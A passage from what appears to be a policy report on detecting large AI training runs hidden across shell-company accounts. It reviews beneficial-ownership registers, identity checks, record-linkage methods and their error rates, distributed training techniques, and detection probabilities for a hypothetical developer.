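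The court struck down the requirement of general public access. It reasoned that anyone with an internet connection could use the register to build a picture of a person's wealth and investments, and could copy and share the details for purposes unrelated to money laundering. The court held that this was a serious interference with the rights to privacy and data protection and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Lawmakers had argued that "legitimate interest", the test in an earlier directive, was hard to define, but the court did not think this justified opening the registers to everybody. It added that journalists and civil-society groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest.

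Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their public registers within days of the judgment. The judgment dealt only with access for the general public. Police, tax authorities, financial intelligence units and banks carrying out customer checks kept their access.

A pooling body would need the kind of access that authorities have. The judgment does not prevent this, but the purpose of the body's searches might, because EU law opens the registers to listed authorities for listed tasks, mainly connected with money laundering, tax and sanctions. Being part of a government does not by itself put a ministry that collects compute reports on that list. Lawmakers would have to add it and explain why knowing who is behind a large training run is worth the intrusion. That case seems fairly easy to make for a few hundred very large customers, but it would be much harder to make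 for every customer of every cloud provider.

The EU's sixth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2024, tries to settle who else may consult the registers. It presumes a legitimate interest for journalists, academics and campaign groups whose work is connected with preventing money laundering, and for people about to do business with a company. It also covers foreign counterparts of the EU's anti-money-laundering authorities, if they can show they need the information for a specific case. A pooling body might use this last route, one case at a time, through one of its member countries outside the EU.

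Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. The European Commission has opened proceedings against 11 of them. In a 2026 test, 12 of the 27 registers were usable from outside the EU. A foreign researcher with a legal right to see an entry may still be unable to log in if the register accepts only a national electronic identity card.

Authorities can also be denied access. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy for blocking access to its national ownership database, even for law enforcement, though it otherwise judged Italy's defences broadly effective. A pooling body that counted Italy among the countries with a central register would have been correct, but it could not have used the register to identify owners.

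### Accuracy: what identity checks can do

Until March 2024, Companies House had little power to question filings in the UK register. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that more than 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. Companies House can now query and reject suspicious filings, and since 18 November 2025 directors and beneficial owners have had to verify their identity with Companies House or an approved agent.

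*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026), a study for the International Tax Observatory in Paris, examined how many people had verified their identity once the requirement applied to them, and whether companies found ways to delay verification. It also scored the approved agents for risk and compared which owners each kind of agent had verified.

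| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Verification by beneficial owners who are also directors | Up 46.2 percentage points |
| Verification by directors | Up 12.8 to 53.0 points |
| Companies' use of a loophole to delay verification | Up 5.4 to 12.6 points |
| Share of agent-verified foreign owners handled by the riskiest tenth of agents | 40.7% |

The loophole arose because existing directors did not have to verify until their company filed its next annual confirmation statement. A company that filed shortly before the deadline could wait up to a year for the next one. Bomare, Collin and Nappert found enough of a pattern to recommend that Companies House treat early filing as a warning sign, though some companies will have filed early for innocent reasons, such as tidying up paperwork before the rules changed. The delay should have run out for nearly everyone by the end of November 2026, so the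 loophole is unlikely to matter much after that. Another country that phases in identity checks could avoid it by setting one date for all companies.

The figure for agents will probably matter for longer. Companies House lets approved professionals check identities on its behalf, and the riskiest tenth of them handled two-fifths of the foreign owners verified this way. One or two very large agents could account for much of that share, so it doesn't mean two-fifths of the checks were bad. But risky agents handled a smaller share of owners based in the UK. A pooling body would be most interested in foreign owners, whose checks are of the most doubtful quality.

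The study's main result also measures compliance rather than accuracy. A register entry implies that the named person exists, agreed to the filing, and really owns the company. Proof of identity supports only the first two. GAO's *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes* includes stolen identities and "straw" owners among the common ways to hide who controls a company. An identity check makes it much harder to use a stolen name, but a straw owner, who lends a real name willingly, will pass.

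Stricter identity checks would not change this, because the nominee behind account (d) could meet all three levels of identity assurance set out by the World Bank. Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* reproduces these levels. At the lowest, people state who they are. At the middle level, they supply a document that someone can check against an official source. At the highest, they appear in person or by supervised video and give biometric data such as fingerprints.

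Denmark has dealt with this more directly. Its business authority automatically compares filings with other government records, and its staff then examine some companies by hand and ask for documents. Tax Justice Network's *How Denmark is verifying beneficial ownership information* (2020) acknowledges that if a company supplies a valid passport and full details, even the best automatic system can't tell a true owner from a decoy. The Danish authority can dissolve a company that fails to produce proper documents, and had dissolved 17 by the time of that account, a tiny number for a whole country. But the method could work well for compute, because staff could examine every customer with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which they could never do for hundreds of thousands of companies.

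European banks also have to tell the registrar when their own records of a customer's owners differ from the register. The sixth directive gives registrars more power to investigate such differences, including by visiting a company's premises. Compute providers could have a similar duty. A provider negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars may learn who really makes the customer's decisions, which would be new information for the registrar. But no discrepancy will appear if a false owner has given the same documents to the bank, the provider and the registrar.

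### Formation: buying a company nobody can trace

A company often first encounters the rules through a formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for a fee. International standards require these agents to identify their customers. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether they do.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries, and varied the emails at random. Some came from an apparently low-risk customer in a small, rich country, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. In others, the supposed customer mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra to avoid them. The researchers recorded whether the agent asked for identity documents and whether certified copies were required, but did not go on to buy the companies.

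Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules made little difference. Offering more money made them less likely to insist on certified documents.

The percentages count only replies, and some of the many agents who did not answer may have recognised a suspicious request and ignored it. An agent who asked for no documents in a first email might have wanted a passport before completing the sale. Some countries have also tightened their rules since. But a customer who wants an untraceable company needs only one willing agent and can easily email a few dozen, so it hardly matters for that purpose whether the true share of careless agents is 22% or 5%.

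Later work suggests that the weakness remains. The same researchers then approached banks as well as agents, this time in the name of real shell companies, and found that neither group paid much attention to how risky a customer looked. FATF's 2026 evaluation of the United States gave its only other Low rating to the supervision of businesses outside finance. According to Pycraft, American lawyers, accountants and company-service providers still have no comprehensive duties against money laundering. The British results on risky agents point to the same weakness, even though the UK requires agents to register and accept supervision before they can verify anyone.

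The finding about tax havens suggests that a plain Delaware company deserves at least as much of an analyst's attention as a customer from a place such as Belize, Seychelles or the Cayman Islands. The Delaware company's owner may have given an agent no documents when it was formed, and since 2025 the company has had no duty to report an owner to the federal government.

### Evidence that registers help investigators

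Most of the evidence that registers are useful comes from the people who use them. A tax official quoted in Open Ownership's *Understanding beneficial ownership data use* said that without direct access to a register, the official has to write to the company or the registrar, wait a week, send one reminder and then another, and perhaps accept a partial answer before enforcement can begin. This "can easily take over three weeks". Officials find it harder still to get information from another country.

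Three weeks is a long time compared with a training run. At three weeks per company, an investigator would need 84 days to trace a chain of four companies one after the other, and each of Alder's accounts lasts 90 days. With direct access to all four registers, the search might take an afternoon if the entries were correct.

U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, concluded from the early evidence that registers have an important role to play in detecting and prosecuting money laundering. It also called for registers to include data checks from the start. Few studies have measured how many more cases investigators solve with a register than without one, though such measurements would be much stronger evidence than testimonials. Three pilot agencies in the United States left, but their departure doesn't show whether registers help investigators. All three left after FinCEN had exempted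 domestic companies, and FinCEN officials said that two of them might want to return, depending on the final rule.

A false filing can still help when it contradicts other records. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, looked up a client called Lantana Trade at Companies House. Its filed accounts described a dormant business, but large sums were passing through its account at the bank. The mismatch was an early clue in what became one of the largest money-laundering scandals in Europe. Wilkinson used company accounts, not an ownership register, but a pooling body could make the same kind of comparison. If a company reports no staff and no income to its registrar but rents 15,000 H100s, it has clearly misled someone.

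### Account (d)

The entry for Alder's shell company would depend on where Alder's lawyers formed it.

| Place of registration | Entry if everyone follows the rules | Entry if Alder wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | None in the federal register | None in the federal register |
| United Kingdom | Alder, if it is British or listed on a recognised exchange, and otherwise perhaps nobody | The nominee, with a verified identity |
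| An EU country | Probably a senior manager of the shell | The nominee |

UK law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person for whom the nominee holds them, so an honest British filer would treat Alder as the shareholder. But if Alder is an unlisted foreign company, it does not count as a registrable owner, and none of its shareholders has a large enough stake to count either. The shell could then truthfully state that it has no registrable owner. In the EU, a company that can find no beneficial owner reports its senior managers instead. In several of these cases, the pooling body would fail to find Alder even if every filing were truthful.

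If Alder does want to hide, the British and European registers at least give the pooling body a person's name. If the registrar will search by personal code, the body can find out whether this nominee fronts other companies that rent compute. It can also consider whether the nominee could plausibly own a business that spends some $65 million on chips in three months, as a retired bookkeeper with forty directorships probably could not. A professional nominee who could lose their licence for lying may well answer truthfully when an official asks who gives the instructions. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will require nominees to disclose the people they act for.

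In Delaware, the pooling body would have to rely on the provider and the shell's bank. American banks still have to identify a company's beneficial owners when it first opens an account, although a February 2026 order excused them from doing so again for each new account. The bank's file may contain the same nominee, but it will also contain the payments into the account, which could help show where the $65 million came from.

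## Matching company records that share no identifier

Some records that reach a pooling body will share no code. One may give an LEI, another a tax number and a third only a name and address. The body has to judge from these details whether the records describe the same company. Computer scientists call this entity resolution, and statisticians call it record linkage.

Matching company records can mean two different tasks. The first is to recognise that "Alder Ltd" in one report and "ALDER LIMITED" in another are the same company. These records look alike, and a computer can measure how similar they are. The second is to discover that two separate companies, such as Alder and its subsidiary, both serve one developer. Their records may not look alike, and it would be wrong to match them as the same company.

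### Cleaning names and addresses

Cleaning removes meaningless differences between records. Software converts names to one case, deletes punctuation and standardizes accented letters, since "Müller AG" may also appear as "Mueller AG". Staff at Spain's central bank do this kind of matching every day, because banks report foreign borrowers to its credit register. In *Beyond Traditional Algorithms*, Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove (2025) list special characters, outdated names and changed legal forms among the main difficulties.

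Most systems also strip legal-form suffixes such as "Ltd", "Inc." and "GmbH". *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) matched business accounts on the software platform GitHub to an employer database this way. Exact comparison of the stripped names gave a confident match for about 64% of accounts. Many of the others were under a brand name, a different transliteration or a subsidiary's name, and matching them required AI tools and human checks. It is safer to move the suffix to a separate field than to delete it, because it can carry information. For example, "ABC GmbH" and "ABC KG" might be two German companies in one group, or one company that changed its legal form.

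Names from non-Latin scripts are harder to match. A Russian or Arabic name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a Chinese company may use an English name that neither translates its Chinese name nor sounds like it. Cleaning won't connect names like these, or connect 7Road International with Megaspeed. The body needs a list of each company's other names, with dates, from a register or an LEI record.

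Besides cleaning addresses, the body should record each company's registered address separately from its headquarters address, and mark any address it knows belongs to a registered agent.

### Choosing candidate pairs

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, used US federal contracting data on 114,230 organisations, which make 6.5 billion pairs. Large systems therefore begin with "blocking", comparing only records that have something in common, such as a distinctive word in the name. In Gupta's data this left 1.5 million pairs, but they included only 68.7% of the true links between companies and their parents, and later steps can't recover the missing links.

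A pool of large compute customers would be small enough for an ordinary computer to compare every pair of records. A pool of 2,000 records, for example, has about two million pairs. Blocking would matter mainly when the body looked up its customers in registers with millions of companies.

### Comparing fields and adding up the evidence

The software compares each pair of records field by field, including names and addresses. It scores some fields only as matching or not. A common measure for names is edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Another is Jaro–Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gives an example of its limits: "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, though they probably refer to different people, while "Robert"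 and "Bob" score 0.50.

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method of combining the fields in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field. The chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same company is m, and the chance that it agrees when they belong to different companies is u. The weights are:

Weight if the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

Weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

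The software adds the weights for all the fields. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose Alder is a British company with accounts in Ireland and Japan, and that it moved its registered office between signing the two contracts. The values of m and u below are invented but plausible.

| Field | Irish report | Japanese report | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name after cleaning | alder | alder | 0.90 | 0.001 | log₂(900) = +9.81 |
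| Country of registration | UK | UK | 0.98 | 0.10 | log₂(9.8) = +3.29 |
| Year of incorporation | 2019 | 2019 | 0.95 | 0.05 | log₂(19) = +4.25 |
| Registered postcode | Cambridge | London | 0.70 | 0.002 | log₂(0.30 / 0.998) = −1.73 |

The total is 15.62. Since 2 to the power of 15.62 is about 50,000, this combination of results is about 50,000 times as likely if the records belong to one company as if they belong to two. The different postcodes lower the total only slightly because companies often move.

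The match is still uncertain, because most pairs are not matches. If 500 of the two million pairs in the pool are true matches, the odds against any one pair are about 4,000 to 1 before the comparison. The evidence shifts the odds to about 12.6 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 93%.

The subsidiary that holds account (b), here called Larch Analytics, is a British company incorporated in 2023 at a different postcode from Alder's. Only the country matches Alder's, and the total is −6.01. The method correctly classifies the two as different companies. Better values of m and u would not change this result, because none of the four fields records who owns Larch.

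The sum assumes the fields are independent. If a report also gave a telephone area code, adding points for both the code and the postcode would count much the same fact twice. Common values also need their own u. Agreement on an ordinary postcode would add 8.5 points in this example, but if the postcode belongs to an agent's address that appears in one record in twenty, agreement should add only 3.8.

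If nobody has labelled any pairs as matches, software can estimate m and u from the data. It starts with rough guesses, calculates how likely each pair is to match, revises m and u, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The two most widely used programs, fastLink and Splink, do this. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which uses Splink to simulate a census based on official registers, notes that versions of the Fellegi–Sunter method still generally do best in comparisons.

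But census linkage matches records of people, and Dasanaike points out that the method typically does much worse on organisations, whose records have no equivalent of a person's sex and date of birth. Governments could partly make up for this by requiring providers to report each customer's date of incorporation, which is easy to obtain and never changes.

### Setting a cut-off

The body next has to choose the score at which it accepts a match. Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct. Recall, which statisticians also call sensitivity, is the share of true matches that the system finds. In the terms of *FlexRL* (2026), which presents a linkage program, false positives lower precision and false negatives lower recall. If a pool contains 100 true matches, and the system declares 80 matches of which 72 are correct, its precision is 90% and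 its recall 72%. Many studies combine the two in one figure, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 80%.

A higher cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall, and organisations differ on which they favour. German official statisticians customarily try to minimise false matches. OpenSanctions, which compiles a public database of people and companies under sanctions, prefers to catch every possible match and have its analysts reject the wrong ones. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenSanctions' rule-based program accepts any pair scoring above 0.15 out of 1. In the paper's test, the program found 99.4% of the true matches, but about 15% of the matches it declared were wrong.

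Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs for match scores, with a person examining the pairs that fall in between. That would suit a pooling body well, because it would have few customers and a lot at stake for each one. Its staff could set the cut-offs far apart and check all the pairs between them.

### Grouping the matches

Matching produces pairs of records, but the body needs groups that each contain all of one company's records. If record 1 matches record 2, and record 2 matches record 3, then records 1 and 3 must belong to the same company too, even if nobody compared them. One false match between two groups of five records therefore creates 25 false pairs.

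One way to limit the damage is to run the matching program on the implied pairs as well, as De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025) do in *TransClean*. If the program rejects many of them, the group probably contains a false match, and a person can look for it. Their method raised F1 by an average of 24 points over ordinary pairwise matching on several datasets. A stricter approach is to join two groups only if no pair of records across them scores very low.

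Some systems show a language model all the records already in a group and ask whether a new one belongs there, which can produce more false matches as the group grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on suppliers to the French public sector, using official company numbers as the correct answers. The models saw only names, cities and postcodes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of similarly named companies when the group had one record and 24.5% when it had 16. Another Claude model and six open models showed the same pattern, with increases of 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. The models also found many more true matches in the larger groups, but for the six open models this was mostly because they accepted more records overall, as they became only slightly better at telling companies apart.

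One false merge also made others more likely. When a group of four records included one from the wrong company, the model Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that company 55% of the time, compared with 31% when all four were correct. A developer that rents from many providers over many months would have one of the largest groups in a pool, so its group would be especially likely to include other companies' records.

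Adding street addresses did not fix the fault in the French data. The fault did not appear in the Czech and Bulgarian data, where one full record was usually enough to identify a company. Han and colleagues recommend using labelled examples to choose a cut-off that gives the precision the user needs. Rechecking the groups afterwards did not help.

### Results on company records

Scores vary greatly with the data and the task. Smith and colleagues tested on pairs that OpenSanctions analysts had already judged. In *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains*, Qi, Li and Guo (2026) took 3,633 company names from LEI records in ten places, including China, Japan and Thailand, and tried to group each company's different names without using addresses. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) grouped about a million company entries from the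 Swiss commercial register by name and checked the groups against official numbers.

| Test | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and related records, in pairs | Rules | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Names from LEI records, in groups | Trained classifier | 95.5% | 33.3% |
| Swiss register entries, in groups | Cautious name matching | 73.3% | 42.2% |

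GPT-4o's almost perfect result is limited evidence about matching companies, because only 23% of the pairs in Smith and colleagues' data concern companies or similar organisations. Another third are matches that follow automatically from earlier ones, so they include no negative examples. A program that answered yes every time would have an F1 of 87%. The language models' remaining errors mainly involved names in different scripts and small slips in the data, such as a date that was off by one, which the models treated as proof that the records described different entities. Newer models may well do better.

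The other two tests are closer to a pooling body's problem because they start from a whole list of companies and measure the final groups. The Swiss result shows that even cautious matching on names makes many errors, since different companies can have nearly the same name. Qi and colleagues show that improving one step may achieve little. A better search raised the share of true pairs among the candidates from 54% to 77%, but the share in the final groups rose only from 32.5% to 33.3%. Nearly all the newly found pairs scored below the cut-off of a classifier that the researchers had deliberately left unchanged. Retraining the classifier might have kept many of these pairs.

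Small tests can hide high error rates. Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove tried several methods on 65 Portuguese cases. Language models such as Microsoft's Copilot had F1 scores above 96%, yet they accepted 40% to 80% of the pairs they should have rejected. One model accepted every wrong pair and still had an F1 of 95.9%. This can happen only if almost all the cases are true matches, and the error rates suggest that about five were not. That is too few to estimate reliably how often these models would merge records of different companies.

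### Different companies in one corporate family

Gupta's study measures the second task directly. American federal contractors must declare their ultimate parent, and Gupta used these declarations to build a test with 13,716 true links between companies and their parents. The links fall into three groups according to how much the two names have in common.

| Names of company and parent | Share of true links | Found by comparing letters | Found by comparing meaning |
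|---|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 55.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% | 64.3% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The method in the last column uses a small language model to turn each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It helps when two names share a word, but not with a pair such as Blue Aerospace and its parent, HEICO, because the ownership can't be inferred from the names.

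Some of these links might have been mistakes in the declarations. To check, Gupta looked for the subsidiaries in lists that parent companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The lists confirmed 64.2% of the links between companies with no distinctive word in common, compared with 0.16% when Gupta paired the companies with the wrong parents' lists. The declarations are still imperfect. Gupta compared two official versions of the data for 248 companies, and the parents listed were substantially different in 18.5% of cases.

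Addresses hardly helped. Only 5.9% of the parents had ever received a federal contract themselves, and the data contained no address for the rest. Even when both companies had an address, at most a tenth of the true pairs shared one. Alder would be slightly easier to match, since it is itself a compute customer and its provider would have a full record of it, but its subsidiary could still be in another city or country.

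Gupta also tried to reconstruct whole corporate families and got 16.6% of them exactly right. Comparing every possible pair, with no blocking, lowered the figure to 14.9% because it produced more false links. The two results are too close to show which approach is better, but they give no reason to think that more computing would solve the problem.

Gupta did not test whether a large language model can identify a company's owner from its training data. Current models can very likely do this for many well-known subsidiaries, and a model with a search engine could look up others. That would be useful, but the model would be recalling or retrieving evidence of ownership, not matching records, so the pooling body should ask for the document that supports each answer.

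### Records made to look unrelated

The company families in Gupta's data had declared their links. A developer that wanted to hide such links could give each of its companies a different name, address, formation agent and director, and could test these choices on the same free software that a pooling body might use.

Benchmarks provide little evidence about deliberate concealment. A benchmark needs correct answers, so it can include only links that someone has already found. OpenSanctions also removes pairs with no searchable detail in common before its analysts see them. Smith and colleagues state that deliberate evasion is outside the scope of their test. A recall of 99% therefore means that the method found 99% of the known matches among records that had something in common. Nobody can calculate recall for successfully concealed links, because their total number is unknown.

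Leaked records provide partial evidence. The files behind the Panama Papers and similar leaks include about 84,000 links between offshore companies and their real owners. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, removed these links and tried to recover them from the remaining network of directors, addresses and agents. In each trial, the program chose between the real owner and a decoy with a similar number of connections.

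One owner in five had no other connection in the records. For these owners, the program did exactly as well as chance, and Bingham proves that no method based only on the pattern of connections could do better, because all such owners look the same in the network. For owners with more than 40 other connections, the program was right about 95% of the time. But the number of connections was not enough by itself. In the Pandora Papers, owners often had several, but these were seldom close in the network to the company they owned, and the program stayed close to chance.

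The proof does not cover names or outside evidence, such as bank records. But it suggests that a pooling body shouldn't expect to find Alder behind account (d) by running customer records through a more sophisticated program. Bingham recommends looking instead at nominee services, mass-registration addresses and other intermediaries, which have many connections because they serve many clients.

### The Transparency Fabric

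Links between different companies have to come from ownership data, which several organisations have tried to assemble. OpenSanctions' *Weaving a deeper sanctions web using data enrichment* describes an early attempt. The project matched 148 companies in its database to LEI records, then used the ownership records in the LEI data to add more than 480 further relationships.

The Transparency Fabric does this on a larger scale. GLEIF, OpenSanctions and Open Ownership, a non-profit that promotes ownership registers, built the first version in 2023 for a competition on cross-border payments. It combined LEI records, sanctions lists and 22.5 million beneficial-ownership records for 8.5 million companies into one network that users can explore on screen. OpenSanctions gives the example of VTB Capital PLC, a British subsidiary of a Russian bank. The subsidiary was not on any sanctions list, but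 the network connected it to its sanctioned parent.

A network like this depends on a common format. Open Ownership converts GLEIF's parent data into its own standard for ownership records, and anyone may download and reuse the result (Irish and Lloyd-Davies 2025, *Global legal entity ownership data available in line with latest version*). A pooling body could put its customer list in the same format.

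A second version, from 2025, added language models that read annual reports. GLEIF's *The Transparency Fabric 2.0* demonstrates them on Bank Saderat PLC, a British bank with links to sanctioned entities. The bank's reports are free to download from Companies House. The display shows the source of each connection, so a user can tell what came from a register and what a model extracted. The partners call it a proof of concept and warn that it may contain AI hallucinations. It also has the same gaps as its sources. If the only record for the company with account (d) names the nominee, joining it to two other databases will add connections to the nominee without identifying whom the nominee represents.

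### Reading subsidiaries out of annual reports

GLEIF now routinely uses language models to extract lists of subsidiaries from companies' annual reports. Companies often disclose their subsidiaries in footnotes or long tables with no standard layout, which take people a long time to copy out. According to Manolova, the model first lists possible subsidiaries, using definitions and examples in its instructions. It then checks the list for omissions and wrong entries, corrects it, and standardises details such as countries and page references. GLEIF can compare the result with a list that a person made from the same report.

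GLEIF also uses existing LEI data to improve the instructions. A program writes many versions, tests them on reports with known answers, and keeps and develops the best ones. After this, a small, cheap model did better than a larger one. Manolova does not say how accurate either was. GLEIF still has people check the results.

The work could make parent data more current, because GLEIF can confirm a relationship or prompt a correction without waiting for a company's annual renewal. But a report usually gives only a subsidiary's name and country, so someone still has to match that name to an LEI or a register entry. Errors in matching add to any errors made in reading the report.

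Even a complete list of Alder's subsidiaries would leave out the reseller with account (e). Linking that account to Alder requires evidence that Alder uses it, which could come from the reseller's contract with Alder, the logins of Alder's engineers, or network traffic. A training run spread over five sites has to exchange model updates between them, so a provider might notice one customer's machines constantly exchanging data with another's.

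## How matching errors would affect the detection of split training runs

How much data Alder's five sites would have to exchange depends on how it trains the model. Ordinary methods would require so much that splitting a run between unconnected providers would hardly be practical, so it would matter little if a pooling body missed some links between accounts. Newer methods require the sites to exchange far less data.

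### Training one model at distant sites

In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model each process a share of the data. After every step, the copies combine their proposed changes to the weights and all apply the same update, so they stay identical. According to *Agora* (2026), which proposes a way to train on scattered hardware, this depends on very fast connections in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. Alder could rent identical chips from five providers, but the chips would not be on one fast network.

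The largest companies can train one model across several of their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers used several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. *multicluster training*, a researcher's notes on the subject, quotes Google's Thomas Kurian saying that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites". NVIDIA tested the approach on its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4, using two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart with about 3,000 chips in total, and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site.

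A method called DiLoCo, from 2023, tolerates much slower connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the total change in its weights, and every site adopts the average:

New shared weights = old shared weights + α × average change at the sites

Here α sets how far to follow the average. DiLoCo's developers found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

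Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) added heavy compression in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, on machines that outside participants contributed. The machines exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant kept the rest and added most of it to its next update.

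With the same compression, the update from a trillion-parameter model, a plausible size for a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP, would be about 220 billion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that in 22 seconds. If the method works as well on a model that large, bandwidth would probably not stop Alder.

Nobody has shown that it does. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens). Alder's run is some 400 times larger. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but only 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison isn't controlled, so better data could have made up for any loss in performance caused by the slow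 connections.

Some projects have trained models with more parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* describes a 100-billion-parameter run on 48 A100 chips in five US data centres, at about 65% of the speed of centralised training, and calls it the largest decentralised run so far. It is unlikely to be the largest by compute, because even at their full rated speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

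Splitting a run also wastes some of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training with DiLoCo at eight sites instead of one reduces model quality as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss grows at that rate as sites multiply, which is a rough assumption, using five sites is equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of about 1.4. Alder's 2×10²⁶ FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP at one site. Alder could avoid the loss by training in stages, one site at a time, but with 15,000 H100s per site the five stages would take 450 days.

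Later stages of training are easier to divide. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted solutions and learns from the ones that score well. Separate machines can write these attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The INTELLECT-2 project spread this work over more than 800 nodes, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. A provider might mistake such a node for one running a finished model.

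### How much splitting matters

At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading developers. Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but thought they were unlikely to do so this decade. It was fairly confident about the engineering but doubted whether volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have supplied only about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed.

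This is little reassurance about Alder, because Alder doesn't need volunteers. Kryś and colleagues distinguish "decentralised" training, where a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge, from "distributed" training, where one organisation coordinates several distant sites. Alder's run is distributed, and its budget is the only limit on how many chips it can rent.

A better reason to doubt that Alder would split its run is that a single site is more convenient. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credit Meta's recent Muse models to one gigawatt-scale cluster. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Companies may still split runs for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of power. Douillard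 (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, presents Google DeepMind's latest method as an answer to the difficulty of keeping thousands of identical chips synchronised. If such methods become common, a split run will not be suspicious in itself, and a developer that wants to hide one will have well-tested software to run it.

The most sceptical view is that this makes the effort futile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the argument of a critic, Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper also warns that authorities could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect the largest runs physically. Kryś and colleagues agree that splitting has become much more feasible, but reply that a run still needs as many chips, even though the new methods change where those chips can be. This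 is a good reply for a pooling body, because adding up accounts is a sensible way to look for a large run while such a run still needs a large total, provided the accounts are large enough for someone to report.

### The chance of detecting Alder

The pooling body knows that account (a) is Alder's. With 4×10²⁵ FLOP in each account, it has to link at least two of the other four to get a total above 10²⁶. Suppose it finds each link with the same probability, r, and that finding or missing one doesn't affect the others. Then:

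Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − r)⁴ − 4r(1 − r)³

The first term subtracted is the chance that the body finds no links, and the second is the chance that it finds exactly one, which can happen in four ways. At r = 0.5, the chance that it finds at least two is 1 − 0.0625 − 0.25, or 68.8%.

| Probability of finding each link (r) | Five accounts of 4×10²⁵ FLOP | Twenty accounts of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
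| 0.9 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 34.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | Under 0.1% |

These figures illustrate how errors combine and are not a forecast. Nobody has measured r for compute customers, and it would differ between developers.

The last column shows the same run divided among twenty accounts. Ten accounts come to exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, so the body needs eleven to exceed that figure and has to link ten of the other nineteen. Finer division helps Alder only if the matching is poor. At r = 0.7 it helps the pooling body, because with more accounts the share it links is more likely to be close to 70%, and it needs only a little over half.

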